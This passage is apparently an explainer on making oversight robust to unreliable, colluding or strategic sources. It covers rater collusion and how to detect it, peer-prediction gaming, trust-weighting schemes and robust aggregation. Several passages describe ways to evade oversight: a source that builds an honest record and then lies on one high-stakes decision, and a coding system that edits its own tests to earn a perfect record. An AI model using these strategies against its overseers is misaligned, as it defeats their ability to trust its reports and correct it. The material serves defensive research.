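Researchers now apply the same model to the preference labels that train language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published in July 2026, introduces a version called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Annotators can prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie, so each error table has three rows and three columns. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly when the true label is A, B or a tie. Someone who picks at random scores one third.

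RGPO drops every pair of answers whose most probable label is a tie. For the remaining pairs, it uses the estimated label and gives a pair more weight in training when the reliable annotators agree on it. A language model then learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

The researchers tested RGPO on two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three training methods and two public datasets. They compared its win rates on automated benchmarks with those from the same training on labels chosen by unweighted vote. RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The smaller gains included a rise from 43.7% to 46.6% on a benchmark of difficult questions with one common training method. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with SimPO, a training method that had performed badly on one of the datasets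 without RGPO.

It's less clear why RGPO helps. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, an unweighted vote left 12% of pairs tied, while RGPO labelled 29% as ties and dropped them. The improvement may come partly from discarding disputed pairs, regardless of who labelled them. RGPO did better than a simpler filter that removed answers the annotators were unsure of, but that filter removed only 4% of the answers. A fairer comparison would have dropped as many disputed pairs as RGPO did, without estimating anyone's reliability.

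The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators. Each pair has a list of answers, and the researchers treated all the answers in the same position on these lists as the work of one annotator. They found systematic differences between the positions, but a reliability score for a position may describe several people.

Low scores can also be unreliable. On MultiPref, most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. An overseer who excluded everyone below that level would remove some reliable newcomers along with the careless raters.

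None of the experiments included strategic raters. The labels came from existing datasets, whose raters were not responding to RGPO and were not known to be colluding. The results therefore support using RGPO against ordinary inconsistency, but they give no evidence about what happens once raters know that agreement earns them influence.

### Two colluders against three honest raters

Agreement between sources can be a very misleading guide to their reliability. In a small example, five raters answer yes/no questions for which both answers are equally common. Three are honest, work independently and are right 70% of the time. The other two collude by giving identical random answers, perhaps because one person runs both accounts.

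Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The colluders always agree with each other. An honest rater and a colluder agree 50% of the time, because the colluder's answer is random. Each honest rater has two honest peers and two colluding ones, so the average agreement with peers is

(0.58 + 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.54.

For a colluder, it is

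(1 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.625.

An overseer who ranks raters by their agreement with others would put the two useless raters at the top.

The Dawid-Skene model fails in the same way. If the algorithm starts from a majority vote, the colluders' shared answer wins unless all three honest raters oppose it, so the colluders match the majority 81.5% of the time and the honest raters 68.5%. In the next round, each colluder has a weight of 1.48 and each honest rater 0.78, so the two colluders outweigh the three honest raters even when those three are unanimous. Further rounds push the colluders' estimated accuracy toward 100% and the honest raters' toward 50%.

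| Method | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| One honest rater | 70% |
| Majority of the three honest raters | 78% |
| Majority of all five raters | 66% |
| Dawid-Skene on all five raters | 50% |

More data makes this worse. The algorithm searches for the explanation that makes the observed answers most probable. If sources answer independently, as it assumes, two guessers are very unlikely to agree on every question, but they would certainly agree if the colluders' answers were always correct. Each additional question multiplies the odds in favour of this wrong explanation by about 1.9 on average.

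Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, found the same weakness in simulations. When half the workers always colluded and gave random answers, both majority voting and models that assume independence were right only about half the time.

Colluders who always give the wrong answer can be easier to handle than those who sometimes answer honestly. In another of these simulations, a small group always answered wrongly, and the Dawid-Skene model learned to invert their answers. When the same group answered honestly on half the questions, the model no longer identified them. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) describes a similar disguise, in which a "crafty" adversary gives wrong answers only on harder questions. The paper's model estimates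 a worker's skill and intention separately, but its experiments covered only the simpler adversary who does not use this disguise.

### Looking for too much agreement

Collusion shows up in the agreement rates. If all five raters in the example were independent, 2 · P(agree) − 1 would equal the product of the two raters' skills for every pair. It is 0.16 for two honest raters, 0 for a mixed pair and 1 for two colluders. If the honest raters' product is 0.16, neither has a skill of 0, so a mixed pair's product can be 0 only if the colluder's skill is 0. But then the product for two colluders would be 0, not 1. No set of individual skills fits these numbers, so some of the raters must depend on each other.

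Song and colleagues built a test on this idea. For each pair of workers, they estimate the probability H that the two collude on a question, using

P(agree) = H + (1 − H) · P(agree if independent).

Two independent workers who are each right 90% of the time on yes/no questions should agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, H is 0.5. The method favours an H of zero so that it doesn't report collusion whenever two workers happen to agree slightly more than expected. In the simulation with half the workers colluding on random answers, it labelled more than 80% of the questions correctly when there were enough of them.

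It is hard to decide how much agreement to expect from independent workers, because people who find the same items confusing will make the same mistakes without colluding. In one real dataset, 39 workers labelled photographs of two species of blue bird. When Song and colleagues assumed that all workers were equally accurate, their method flagged 446 of the 741 pairs as colluding. With a full Dawid-Skene error table for each worker, it flagged none. Nobody knows whether any of these workers colluded, but the full model also labelled the birds much more accurately, so most of the 446 were probably false alarms.

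In a second dataset, some of the 123 workers had admitted to colluding on product ratings. The method recovered the pattern of collusion fairly clearly when it used the more flexible versions of the model, but it also flagged some innocent pairs.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the whole table of agreement rates instead of one pair at a time. If there are K possible labels, K² numbers are enough to describe how an honest rater agrees with everyone else. The honest raters' columns therefore share a simple pattern, and a clustering algorithm can separate them from columns that do not fit it.

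The method needs honest raters who are better than chance, independent given the truth, and different enough from one another. It also needs more than K² of them, where K is the number of possible answers, so at least five for yes/no questions and 26 for questions with five possible answers. Adversaries may coordinate freely, but the method assumes that they haven't seen the honest raters' answers.

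The clustering produces two groups but doesn't identify which one is honest. To identify it, Traganitis and Giannakis either assume that most raters are honest or start from one rater the overseer already trusts. In their tests on artificial and real data, a single trusted rater was often enough to keep accuracy high even when adversaries outnumbered everyone else. The adversaries in these tests all gave the same wrong answer on a chosen share of the items.

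The method had more difficulty when adversaries behaved like ordinary, fallible raters on the items they did not corrupt. When adversaries made up 30% of the raters and corrupted only a few items, the algorithm put all the raters in one group and detected none of the adversaries. Such an attack hardly affects average accuracy, but an adversary may want to change only a few particular labels.

Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that raters' reliability on yes/no questions can be estimated from their agreement even when almost half of them are bad. Of n raters, at least n/2 + 2 must err independently of everyone else, at a fixed rate below 50%. The rest can do anything, including collude perfectly, so the method can tolerate 48 bad raters out of 100. If exactly half are honest, two opposite explanations can fit the agreement rates equally well, each making a different half look honest.

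When honest raters are independent, collusion shows up in the data as suspicious agreement, so *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes too far in calling collusion impossible to detect without ground-truth labels. But knowing that two groups disagree is not enough to tell which one to believe.

Honest sources may not be independent in much oversight work. Raters who learned from the same guidelines may share a misunderstanding, and LLM judges often make correlated errors. A detector that treats shared mistakes as a sign of collusion could remove a large group of honest sources and leave a few unusual ones.

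### Adding a few trusted ratings

An overseer who checks some items personally doesn't need most raters to be honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as answers for a training set. Most raters may be unreliable, and the unreliable ones may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

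In the simplest version there are as many items as raters, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n | number of raters, and also of items |
| α | share of raters who are reliable |
| β | share of items that the manager wants to keep |
| ε | how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall below that of the truly best ones |
| k | number of ratings from each worker |
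| k₀ | number of ratings by the manager |

The theorem says that the manager can find a suitable set of βn items with a probability of at least 99% if

k ≥ c₁ / (β · α³ · ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ c₂ · log(1/(αβε)) / (β · ε²),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Neither bound contains n. A manager with ten million items needs no more personal ratings than one with a hundred thousand, provided that α, β and ε stay the same.

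The method works because reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best. They therefore form a group of at least αn people with similar lists of favourites, where n is the number of raters and α is the fraction who are reliable. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five candidate groups. The manager rates some random items and uses those ratings to find the group to trust.

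Two raters rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm can't compare their lists directly. It fills in the gaps by choosing a list of favourites for every rater, so that the lists match the ratings as closely as possible while following a small number of common patterns. It then scores each list against the manager's ratings and combines the best αn lists into one selection.

The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Without them, a dishonest group could copy the reliable group's behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups would be equally large and consistent, so the manager could not tell them apart from the raters' ratings alone.

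The method holds up well against sources that adapt. Each worker rates randomly assigned items, so colluders can't choose to rate only the items they care about. The manager rates after all the workers have finished, so workers can't behave well on just the items the manager will check. The method still assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly share the manager's ranking, although some may be harsher than others.

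The bounds describe how the number of ratings grows, and are not practical instructions. Suppose a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best tenth of the items, and the error tolerance ε is 0.1. Even if both constants were 1, the theorem would require about 6,200 ratings from the manager and 12.5 million from each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the worker bound can probably be improved, but that the manager's is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. Halving ε multiplies the worker bound by 16 and the manager's by a little over four.

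The guarantee also applies to the average quality of the selection, so if ε is 0.05 and the manager selects 1,000 items, 50 could be worthless while the rest are as good as possible. That may be acceptable in a set of essays, but it is a serious problem if a few harmful examples could change how a model behaves.

### Paying raters for agreement

All these methods take the raters' behaviour as given and try to find the reliable ones. Peer prediction tries to make more raters reliable by paying each one according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. In the simplest version, a rater earns a payment whenever their answer matches that of a randomly chosen other rater.

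If everyone else judges carefully and reports honestly, a rater does best by doing the same, because a careful answer is the one most likely to match theirs. Economists call this an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. But if everyone answers yes to every question, all the answers match, and again nobody gains by changing alone. This uninformative equilibrium earns raters a higher reward than honesty does, for much less work.

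Newer versions correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A group that always answers yes then receives no reward, because its members' answers to two unrelated questions match as often as their answers to the same question.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that the correction does not solve the problem, because raters can coordinate on something easy to observe but irrelevant. Students who grade each other's essays could give high marks to long essays and low marks to short ones without reading them. Their marks would vary from essay to essay and still agree perfectly.

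The payments are easy to calculate when raters are right 70% of the time on evenly split yes/no questions, a match pays 1, and an easily checked feature such as length also divides the items evenly.

| What all the raters do | Payment for a match | Payment after subtracting chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge carefully | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Always answer yes | 1 | 0 |
| Report the cheap feature | 1 | 0.50 |

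Gao and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their result covers any scheme that relies only on the raters' reports, needs no prior knowledge of how those reports are distributed, and can handle any group of three or more raters. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the raters would earn more by reporting an irrelevant feature that takes no effort to observe than by judging carefully. The proof depends on the scheme having no way to identify which feature the overseer wants. If two features produce the same pattern of agreement, raters receive the same payments for reporting either one, so they will prefer the one that takes no effort.

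The theorem shows which behaviour pays best, but people do not always adopt it. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. Several studies found that people reported honestly under peer prediction, but another found that they settled on uninformative answers.

Researchers have also begun to use peer prediction on AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes it as a way to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model to judge them. The paper describes its method as incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each source's best choice. Its theorems cover a model that deceives alone, and it leaves collusion largely to future research. Language models with similar training might also respond to the same irrelevant features without communicating.

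Since the overseer can usually get a few trusted ratings, Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using them. In both, the overseer checks each report with probability p and pays for agreement with the trusted rating. For unchecked reports, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays everyone the same amount.

Suppose careful judgment costs the rater 0.02 per item, the trusted ratings are always right, and the payment for a checked item also subtracts chance agreement. A careful rater then expects to earn 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 on a checked item, and a rater who reports the easily observed feature expects to earn nothing. If the payment for unchecked items is fixed, careful work is worthwhile when 0.20p > 0.02, where p is the fraction of reports checked, so the overseer must check more than 10% of them.

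If peer prediction sets the pay for unchecked items, careful work by everyone beats coordination on the cheap feature only when

0.20p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.02 > 0.50(1 − p),

which requires checks on about 71% of reports. Below that level, honesty is still an equilibrium, but all the raters would earn more by coordinating. Smaller peer payments would narrow the gap. However, Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, none of the existing schemes they examined can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium with fewer checks than the fixed payment needs.

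The fixed payment also gives a stronger guarantee that careful work is a rater's best choice. The guarantee holds even if everyone else colludes, because the rater's pay no longer depends on what other raters do. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class.

Their comparison counts only the checks and ignores the cost of rewards, which is more reasonable for grades or points than for wages. They also assume that raters can't predict which items the overseer will check, and that the easily measured feature, such as length, predicts the trusted rating less well than careful judgment does. If experts also favour long answers, a rater who only measures length may pass their checks. The payments won't deter a saboteur who is willing to lose a few cents per item to change what a model learns.

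## Weighting sources by their track record

Some reports concern events whose outcome the overseer will eventually see. For example, a pollster might give the probability that a candidate will win, or a monitor might give the probability that a code change will crash a program. The overseer doesn't need gold questions here, because every report becomes a test once the outcome is known.

### Multiplicative weights

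The usual method gives every source the same weight at the start and then repeats four steps:

1. Each source reports a probability p that the event will happen.
2. The overseer averages the reports by weight, or follows one source at random, choosing heavier sources more often.
3. The overseer observes the outcome r, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
4. The overseer multiplies each source's weight by 1 − η · ℓ(p, r).

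The loss ℓ measures how wrong the report was, from 0 to 1, and the learning rate η determines how much weight a source loses for a mistake. If η is 0.1, a completely wrong report reduces the source's weight by 10%. A source with 10 such mistakes ends up with about eight times the weight of a source with 30.

Regret is the overseer's total loss minus the total loss of whichever single source turns out to have done best. A method has "no regret" if the regret per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the classical bound for an overseer who follows a random source in proportion to weight. The expected total loss is at most

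(1 + η) · m + ln(K) / η,

where K is the number of sources and m is the total loss of the best one. With ten sources, a learning rate of 0.1 and a best source whose losses add up to 100, the overseer loses at most 133.

Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, this guarantee doesn't assume that sources make independent errors. It also doesn't need most of them to be honest, since one good source is enough. But it only limits the overseer's errors relative to the best source's, so if every source is poor, the overseer's decisions will be poor too. Also, m counts errors in the best source's reports, which may be less accurate than its beliefs.

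### Losses that reward honesty

Sources may care about their weight because it brings influence, reputation or work. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite the website FiveThirtyEight, which rated pollsters and gave those with better records more weight in its election forecasts. They assume that each source wants the highest expected weight after the next update. Whether such a source reports honestly depends on how the overseer measures loss.

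Suppose a source believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports a probability of p. Absolute loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, so the source expects a loss of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. Squared loss is the square of that distance, and its expected value, 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², is lowest at p = 0.6.

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
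| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1 (certain) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A loss is proper if sources minimise it, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Squared loss is proper and absolute loss is not.

Exaggeration can destroy useful information. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one source is certain that an event will happen and another gives it a probability of 0.49. The average of their beliefs is about 0.75, which favours the event. Under absolute loss, the second source reports 0 and the average drops to 0.5, which favours neither outcome.

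Squared loss solves the problem if it is also what the overseer cares about. But an overseer who makes yes-or-no decisions may care about how many are wrong, which corresponds to absolute loss. The overseer can still update the weights with a proper loss, but the source with the lowest squared loss may not have the lowest absolute loss.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this mismatch does lasting harm. If sources are honest, an overseer who picks sources at random can bring the average loss as close as desired to the best source's. If sources instead want to gain weight, no algorithm that meets some mild technical conditions can do this in the worst case. The best method in the paper guarantees at most 2.62 times the best source's loss. This guarantee is weak, but in the paper's simulations the methods that encourage honesty had much lower regret than the standard one.

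### Sources that compete for a share

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that sources care about their share of the total weight, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. They therefore assume that a source wants to maximise its probability of selection in the next round, which equals its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With this division, called normalisation, a source can again gain by misreporting, even under squared loss.

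Suppose 99 sources report that an event is impossible, and one more source thinks its probability is 0.5. All have equal weight, and η is 0.5. If the event happens, the other 99 lose half their weight, so any weight the last source keeps is about twice as large a share of the total as it would be if the event didn't happen. The source therefore gains more from scoring well if the event happens. Its best report is about 0.66, which is 16 percentage points above what it believes, even though this raises its expected share only from 1.31% to 1.33%.

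Freeman and colleagues repair this with a wagering rule, under which sources bet part of their weight against each other. If π_i is the share of source i, the new share is

π_i · (1 − η · (ℓ_i − average loss)),

where the average weights each source's loss by its current share. Suppose three sources have equal shares and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 0.5. The average loss is 0.3, so their shares become 36.7%, 35% and 28.3%. These add up to 100%, because what one source loses the others win, and the overseer never has to normalise.

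A source's new share now falls linearly with its own loss, so it does best by minimising its expected loss. If the loss is proper, that means reporting honestly. Regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K), which grows as slowly as the best possible bound for general losses.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on predictions of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight competition, using forecasts from people who had predicted all 267 games of a season. The rule performed almost exactly as well as standard multiplicative weights on the same forecasts. This suggests that rewarding honesty sacrifices little accuracy, but the test can't show how much accuracy honesty adds, because the forecasts were made for a different scoring system.

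### Seeing only one source per round

Sometimes an overseer can get only one source's report on each case, and so learns only that source's loss. The standard solution is to divide the observed loss by the probability of choosing that source, which gives the right estimate on average. If the overseer had a 1% chance of choosing a source and its loss is 0.5, the estimate is 50, which is large enough to push a weight below zero. Freeman and colleagues keep the estimates smaller by sometimes choosing a source completely at random, but these random choices add to the regret.

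With Freeman and colleagues' method, regret can grow in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, proved that no choice of settings avoids this in the worst case. But Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to the observed losses brings the growth back to about √T, and they also give new algorithms that achieve this rate. Like Freeman and colleagues, they assume sources care only about the next round.

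### Sources that plan ahead

Under the wagering rule, a source that wants influence over many rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) describe an earlier result that, under a standard method, such a source gains most by reporting something close to its true belief. The difference is at most proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

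In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) developed the first no-regret method under which exact honesty is best for sources that plan ahead. They assume that a source wants the overseer to select it in future rounds and may care about any of those rounds more than others.

Their method replaces weights with random penalty points. For each past round, the overseer draws one source at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is its loss in that round. The overseer then follows the source with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next selection. A lower loss always means a lower chance of a penalty, so honesty helps the source in every later round.

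The lottery is very noisy. Suppose two of ten sources have average losses of 0.1 and 0.3. After 1,000 rounds, they will have about 52 and 57 points on average, and the better source will be ahead only about two-thirds of the time. After 100,000 rounds it will almost certainly be ahead.

| Method | What a source wants | Regret when all sources report | Regret when only one reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
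| Freeman and colleagues | Selection in the next round | √(T ln K) | T^(2/3) · (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| Zimmert and Marinov | Selection in the next round | Not the paper's subject | √(KT) |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Selection in any future rounds | √(KT) · log T | T^(2/3) · K^(1/3) · log T |

The proof also requires that each source's beliefs about the outcome of one round don't depend on the outcomes of other rounds. This assumption is doubtful when the overseer asks for many judgments about the same AI system, since one surprising failure should change what a source expects in the next case.

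### A long honest record and one betrayal

All of these results assume that sources want influence for its own sake. A source may instead want to change one particular decision, and the easiest way to gain the influence it needs may be to report honestly until that decision comes up.

Suppose ten sources judge 1,000 cases under ordinary multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. Nine of them are each wrong on 100 cases, and the tenth is always right because it is building up trust. The tenth source then holds 99.98% of the weight, so its first lie decides the case. The lie reduces its weight by a tenth, which barely changes its share. It could outvote the other nine on 80 cases in a row, even if all nine were right every time.

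A no-regret guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits the total loss over many decisions. With ten sources and 10,000 decisions, the bound of Freeman and colleagues allows a regret of up to 303, or 0.03 per decision. One wrong decision adds at most 1 to the total loss. If 9,999 of the decisions can each cost at most $1 and the last can cost $100,000, a single lie on the last one can do $10 of damage per decision on average while adding only 0.0001 to the average recorded loss.

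The essay *low stakes alignment* relies on a similar guarantee for AI systems that keep learning while in use. If conditions change, a system may perform badly for a while, but retraining on new data will eventually correct it. The total harm from these mistakes is small if every decision has low stakes. Otherwise, the system could do irreversible harm before any retraining.

### Limiting what a trusted source can do

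The simplest protection is to cap each source's weight. Suppose the source with the best record gives an action a 0 probability of harm, and nine others give it 0.9. If the first source has 99.98% of the weight, the weighted average is close to zero. If its weight is capped at 30%, the average is 0.63, which would block the action at a threshold of 0.5.

The cap reduces accuracy when the best source is right and the others are wrong. It can also weaken the incentive to report honestly, because a source at the cap can lose weight through a bad result but can't gain any through a good one. Such a source may prefer cautious reports that avoid large losses. Taking the median of the reports would limit any single source's influence even without a track record, but neither method helps much if one person can return under several new names.

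Another remedy is to multiply each loss by the stakes of the decision, so that sources can't earn much trust on trivial cases. Suppose the most important decision has stakes of 1, and each of 10,000 minor ones has stakes of 1/100,000. Nine of ten sources are wrong on 10% of the minor cases, and the other is always right. Even with η = 0.5, the source that is always right has only about 10.04% of the weight when the important decision arrives, barely more than an equal share of 10%.

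This protects the decision by giving no source much influence over it, even the good ones. The regret bound also becomes useless when the stakes are this uneven, because the proof by Freeman and colleagues puts it at about 5.1 and the total loss can't exceed 1.1.

The overseer can also discard old results, so that a source can't keep its influence through early accuracy alone. If only the last 100 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example count, each of the nine ordinary sources has ten counted mistakes. The perfect source then holds 24% of the weight instead of 99.98%, and can no longer outvote the other nine on its own. But a shorter memory makes the record less precise. For a source with 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points after 100 cases and 2 points after 1,000. A source that has lied also recovers its full weight after 100 honest reports.

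Reacting strongly to recent results has a similar drawback. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) study a system that takes a weighted average of two sources' reports. One source is honest and right with a fixed probability μ. The other knows the true outcome and tries to maximize the system's loss. If the malicious source has to plan all its reports in advance, it can do little better than lie every time. It soon loses its weight, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the honest source's error rate.

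An adversarial source that can adapt does more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, analyse one that lies when its weight is high, then tells the truth until a mistake by the honest source restores its weight. If the honest source is right 90% of the time and a wrong report halves a source's weight, the adversary can alternate between a half and a third of the total weight while telling the truth in about nine rounds out of ten. The overseer's average loss is then 0.115, compared with 0.10 from following the honest source alone, and it stays at that level however long the process runs.

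Bayraktar and colleagues prove that shrinking the learning rate over time brings the average back to 0.10. But each new mistake then counts for less, so the overseer reacts more slowly when a source with a long honest record starts to lie, and no single learning rate handles both kinds of source well.

### The influence limiter

The influence limiter makes a source do measurable good before it can do comparable harm. Resnick and Sami introduced this method in 2007 for systems that predict how much a person will like a film, book or other item, and they summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

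Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and the system updates its prediction of a person's rating after each. When the person later rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction's error. The limiter restricts how far a rater can move the next prediction, so that the largest possible harm can't exceed the rater's net contribution so far plus a small starting allowance of c/n. Each identity can therefore do at most c/n of net harm, and an attacker with n identities can do at most c.

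Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and a rating with full influence can increase the error by at most 1. A newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01, which gives it 1% of full influence. Suppose also that each of the newcomer's ratings would reduce the error by 0.2 at full influence. The first rating then reduces the error by about 0.002 and raises the allowance to 0.012. The allowance grows by 20% with every item, and the newcomer reaches full influence after 26 items. To protect against 10,000 fake identities, the starting allowance would have to be a hundred times smaller, and a newcomer would need 51 items.

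An honest newcomer's early ratings are mostly wasted. The information lost from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami prove that any equally robust method must lose about that much in the worst case. Some loss is unavoidable because the system cannot tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings.

The influence limiter also makes copying less useful than it is under multiplicative weights, where a source that repeats the best source's reports gets the same weight as the original. With the limiter, a rating that repeats the current prediction doesn't change it, so the rater gets no credit.

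A source can still betray the overseer once after a long honest record, but the benefit from the honest period nearly offsets the harm. This holds only if the overseer measures benefit and harm in the same units. If a correct report on a $1 decision earned as much credit as one on a $100,000 decision, the source could earn trust on small decisions and use it to determine a large one. If the overseer instead measures credit in dollars, the source would need to improve nearly 100,000 of the $1 decisions before it could determine the $100,000 one. Honest sources would also have little influence over that decision, so the overseer would need another way to make it.

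The limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A rating can also change how the system interprets later ratings, and Resnick and Sami leave attacks that exploit this to future work.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a central algorithm that limits the harm dishonest members can do to a community as a whole by learning which pairs of members should deal with each other. Honest members then do nearly as well as if they had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves, even if most of the community is dishonest and coordinates its attacks.

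Over k interactions per member, each dishonest member adds a loss that grows at most in proportion to ρ · k^(2/3), where ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. Christiano also proves that no method can avoid a loss proportional to ρ · √k, because honest members need that much experience to identify each dishonest one. Both losses scale with ρ, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single interaction can cause one.

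### Outcomes the overseer can trust

All these methods need outcomes, and much of AI oversight doesn't produce any. When a rater says that one answer is kinder or more helpful than another, no later event shows whether the rater was right. Expert checks of a random sample can stand in for outcomes, but the record then measures agreement with the expert and grows slowly. If the expert checks 5% of cases, it takes 20,000 cases to build a record of 1,000 checked cases.

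Some outcomes arrive too late to correct a source's weight promptly. If a monitor judges 500 actions a day and the consequences take 30 days to appear, it can give 15,000 dishonest judgments before its weight begins to fall.

Some outcomes become known only after certain decisions. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who cares about reputation and recommends either a risky action or a safe one. The world learns whether the risky action would have worked only if someone carries it out. Monitors can create the same problem. If the overseer blocks every action that a monitor flags, nobody finds out which of those actions were harmless. The overseer may discover the monitor's missed attacks but not its false alarms, so the monitor risks less damage to its record by flagging too much than by flagging too little. The overseer could let some flagged actions through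 to learn the outcome, but only where a mistake would do little harm.

The source must also be unable to change the outcome. If a coding system predicts that its program will pass a set of tests and can also edit those tests, it can achieve a perfect record with a program that doesn't work. The regret bounds take the recorded outcome as given, so the overseer would eventually give that system the most weight.

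## Combining reports so that no source has much influence

An overseer who can't tell which sources are bad can still limit the damage by combining their reports with a robust rule, meaning one whose result a minority of bad reports can't move far. Such a rule works without gold questions, a track record or later outcomes, so the overseer can use it even on a single batch of reports from unfamiliar sources. Engineers use the same idea to combine redundant sensors.

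### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose five judges score an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0 out of 10, and the 0 comes from a broken or dishonest judge. The mean is 6, which is lower than every honest score. The median, the middle score when sorted, is 7. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Dropping one of each leaves 7, 7 and 8, which average 7.33.

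The geometric median extends the median to reports that contain several numbers, such as separate scores for accuracy and clarity. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. A computer can find it by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average of the reports. Each report's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, so distant reports count for little.

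The breakdown point of a rule is the share of corrupted reports at which someone can push the result arbitrarily far from the truth.

| Rule | Bad reports out of five that break it | Breakdown point with many reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 0% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping a fifth from each end | 2 | 20% |
| Median | 3 | 50% |
| Geometric median | 3 | 50% |

The breakdown point still matters on a scale from 0 to 10, even though nobody can push a score arbitrarily far. As long as most of the scores are honest, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores.

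Sports judging has long used trimmed means to guard against bribery. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study experts of equal accuracy who answer a yes/no question. Up to k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's answers and collude, and the rule maker doesn't know how the honest experts' errors are related. If the share of adversaries is small enough and the rule maker measures error by absolute loss, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. With ten experts, two possible adversaries and seven yes votes, the rule drops two votes from each side, which leaves five yes votes out of six, or a probability of 83%. The rule maker has to know a limit on the number of adversaries, and adding experts doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same.

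Robust rules can also discard good information when every source is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with an odd number of reports, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many reports there are. If honest raters are split almost evenly between two views, the median gives the larger group's view and ignores the other.

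### Staying within the honest range

A source that knows the overseer uses a median has no reason to report 0. The table shows the effect of the fifth judge's choice of score when the four honest scores are 7, 7, 8 and 8.

| Fifth score | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 7.33 | 7 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 7.33 | 7 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 7.67 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.67 | 8 |

Of these rules, the median best limits the effect of wild scores, but it is also the most vulnerable to a plausible one. A 7 from the fifth judge does as much harm to the median as a 0, and nobody would question it. Changing that score from 8 to 7 lowers the median by a full point but the mean by only 0.2. If the overseer accepts answers with a median of at least 7.5, this judge alone decides the outcome.

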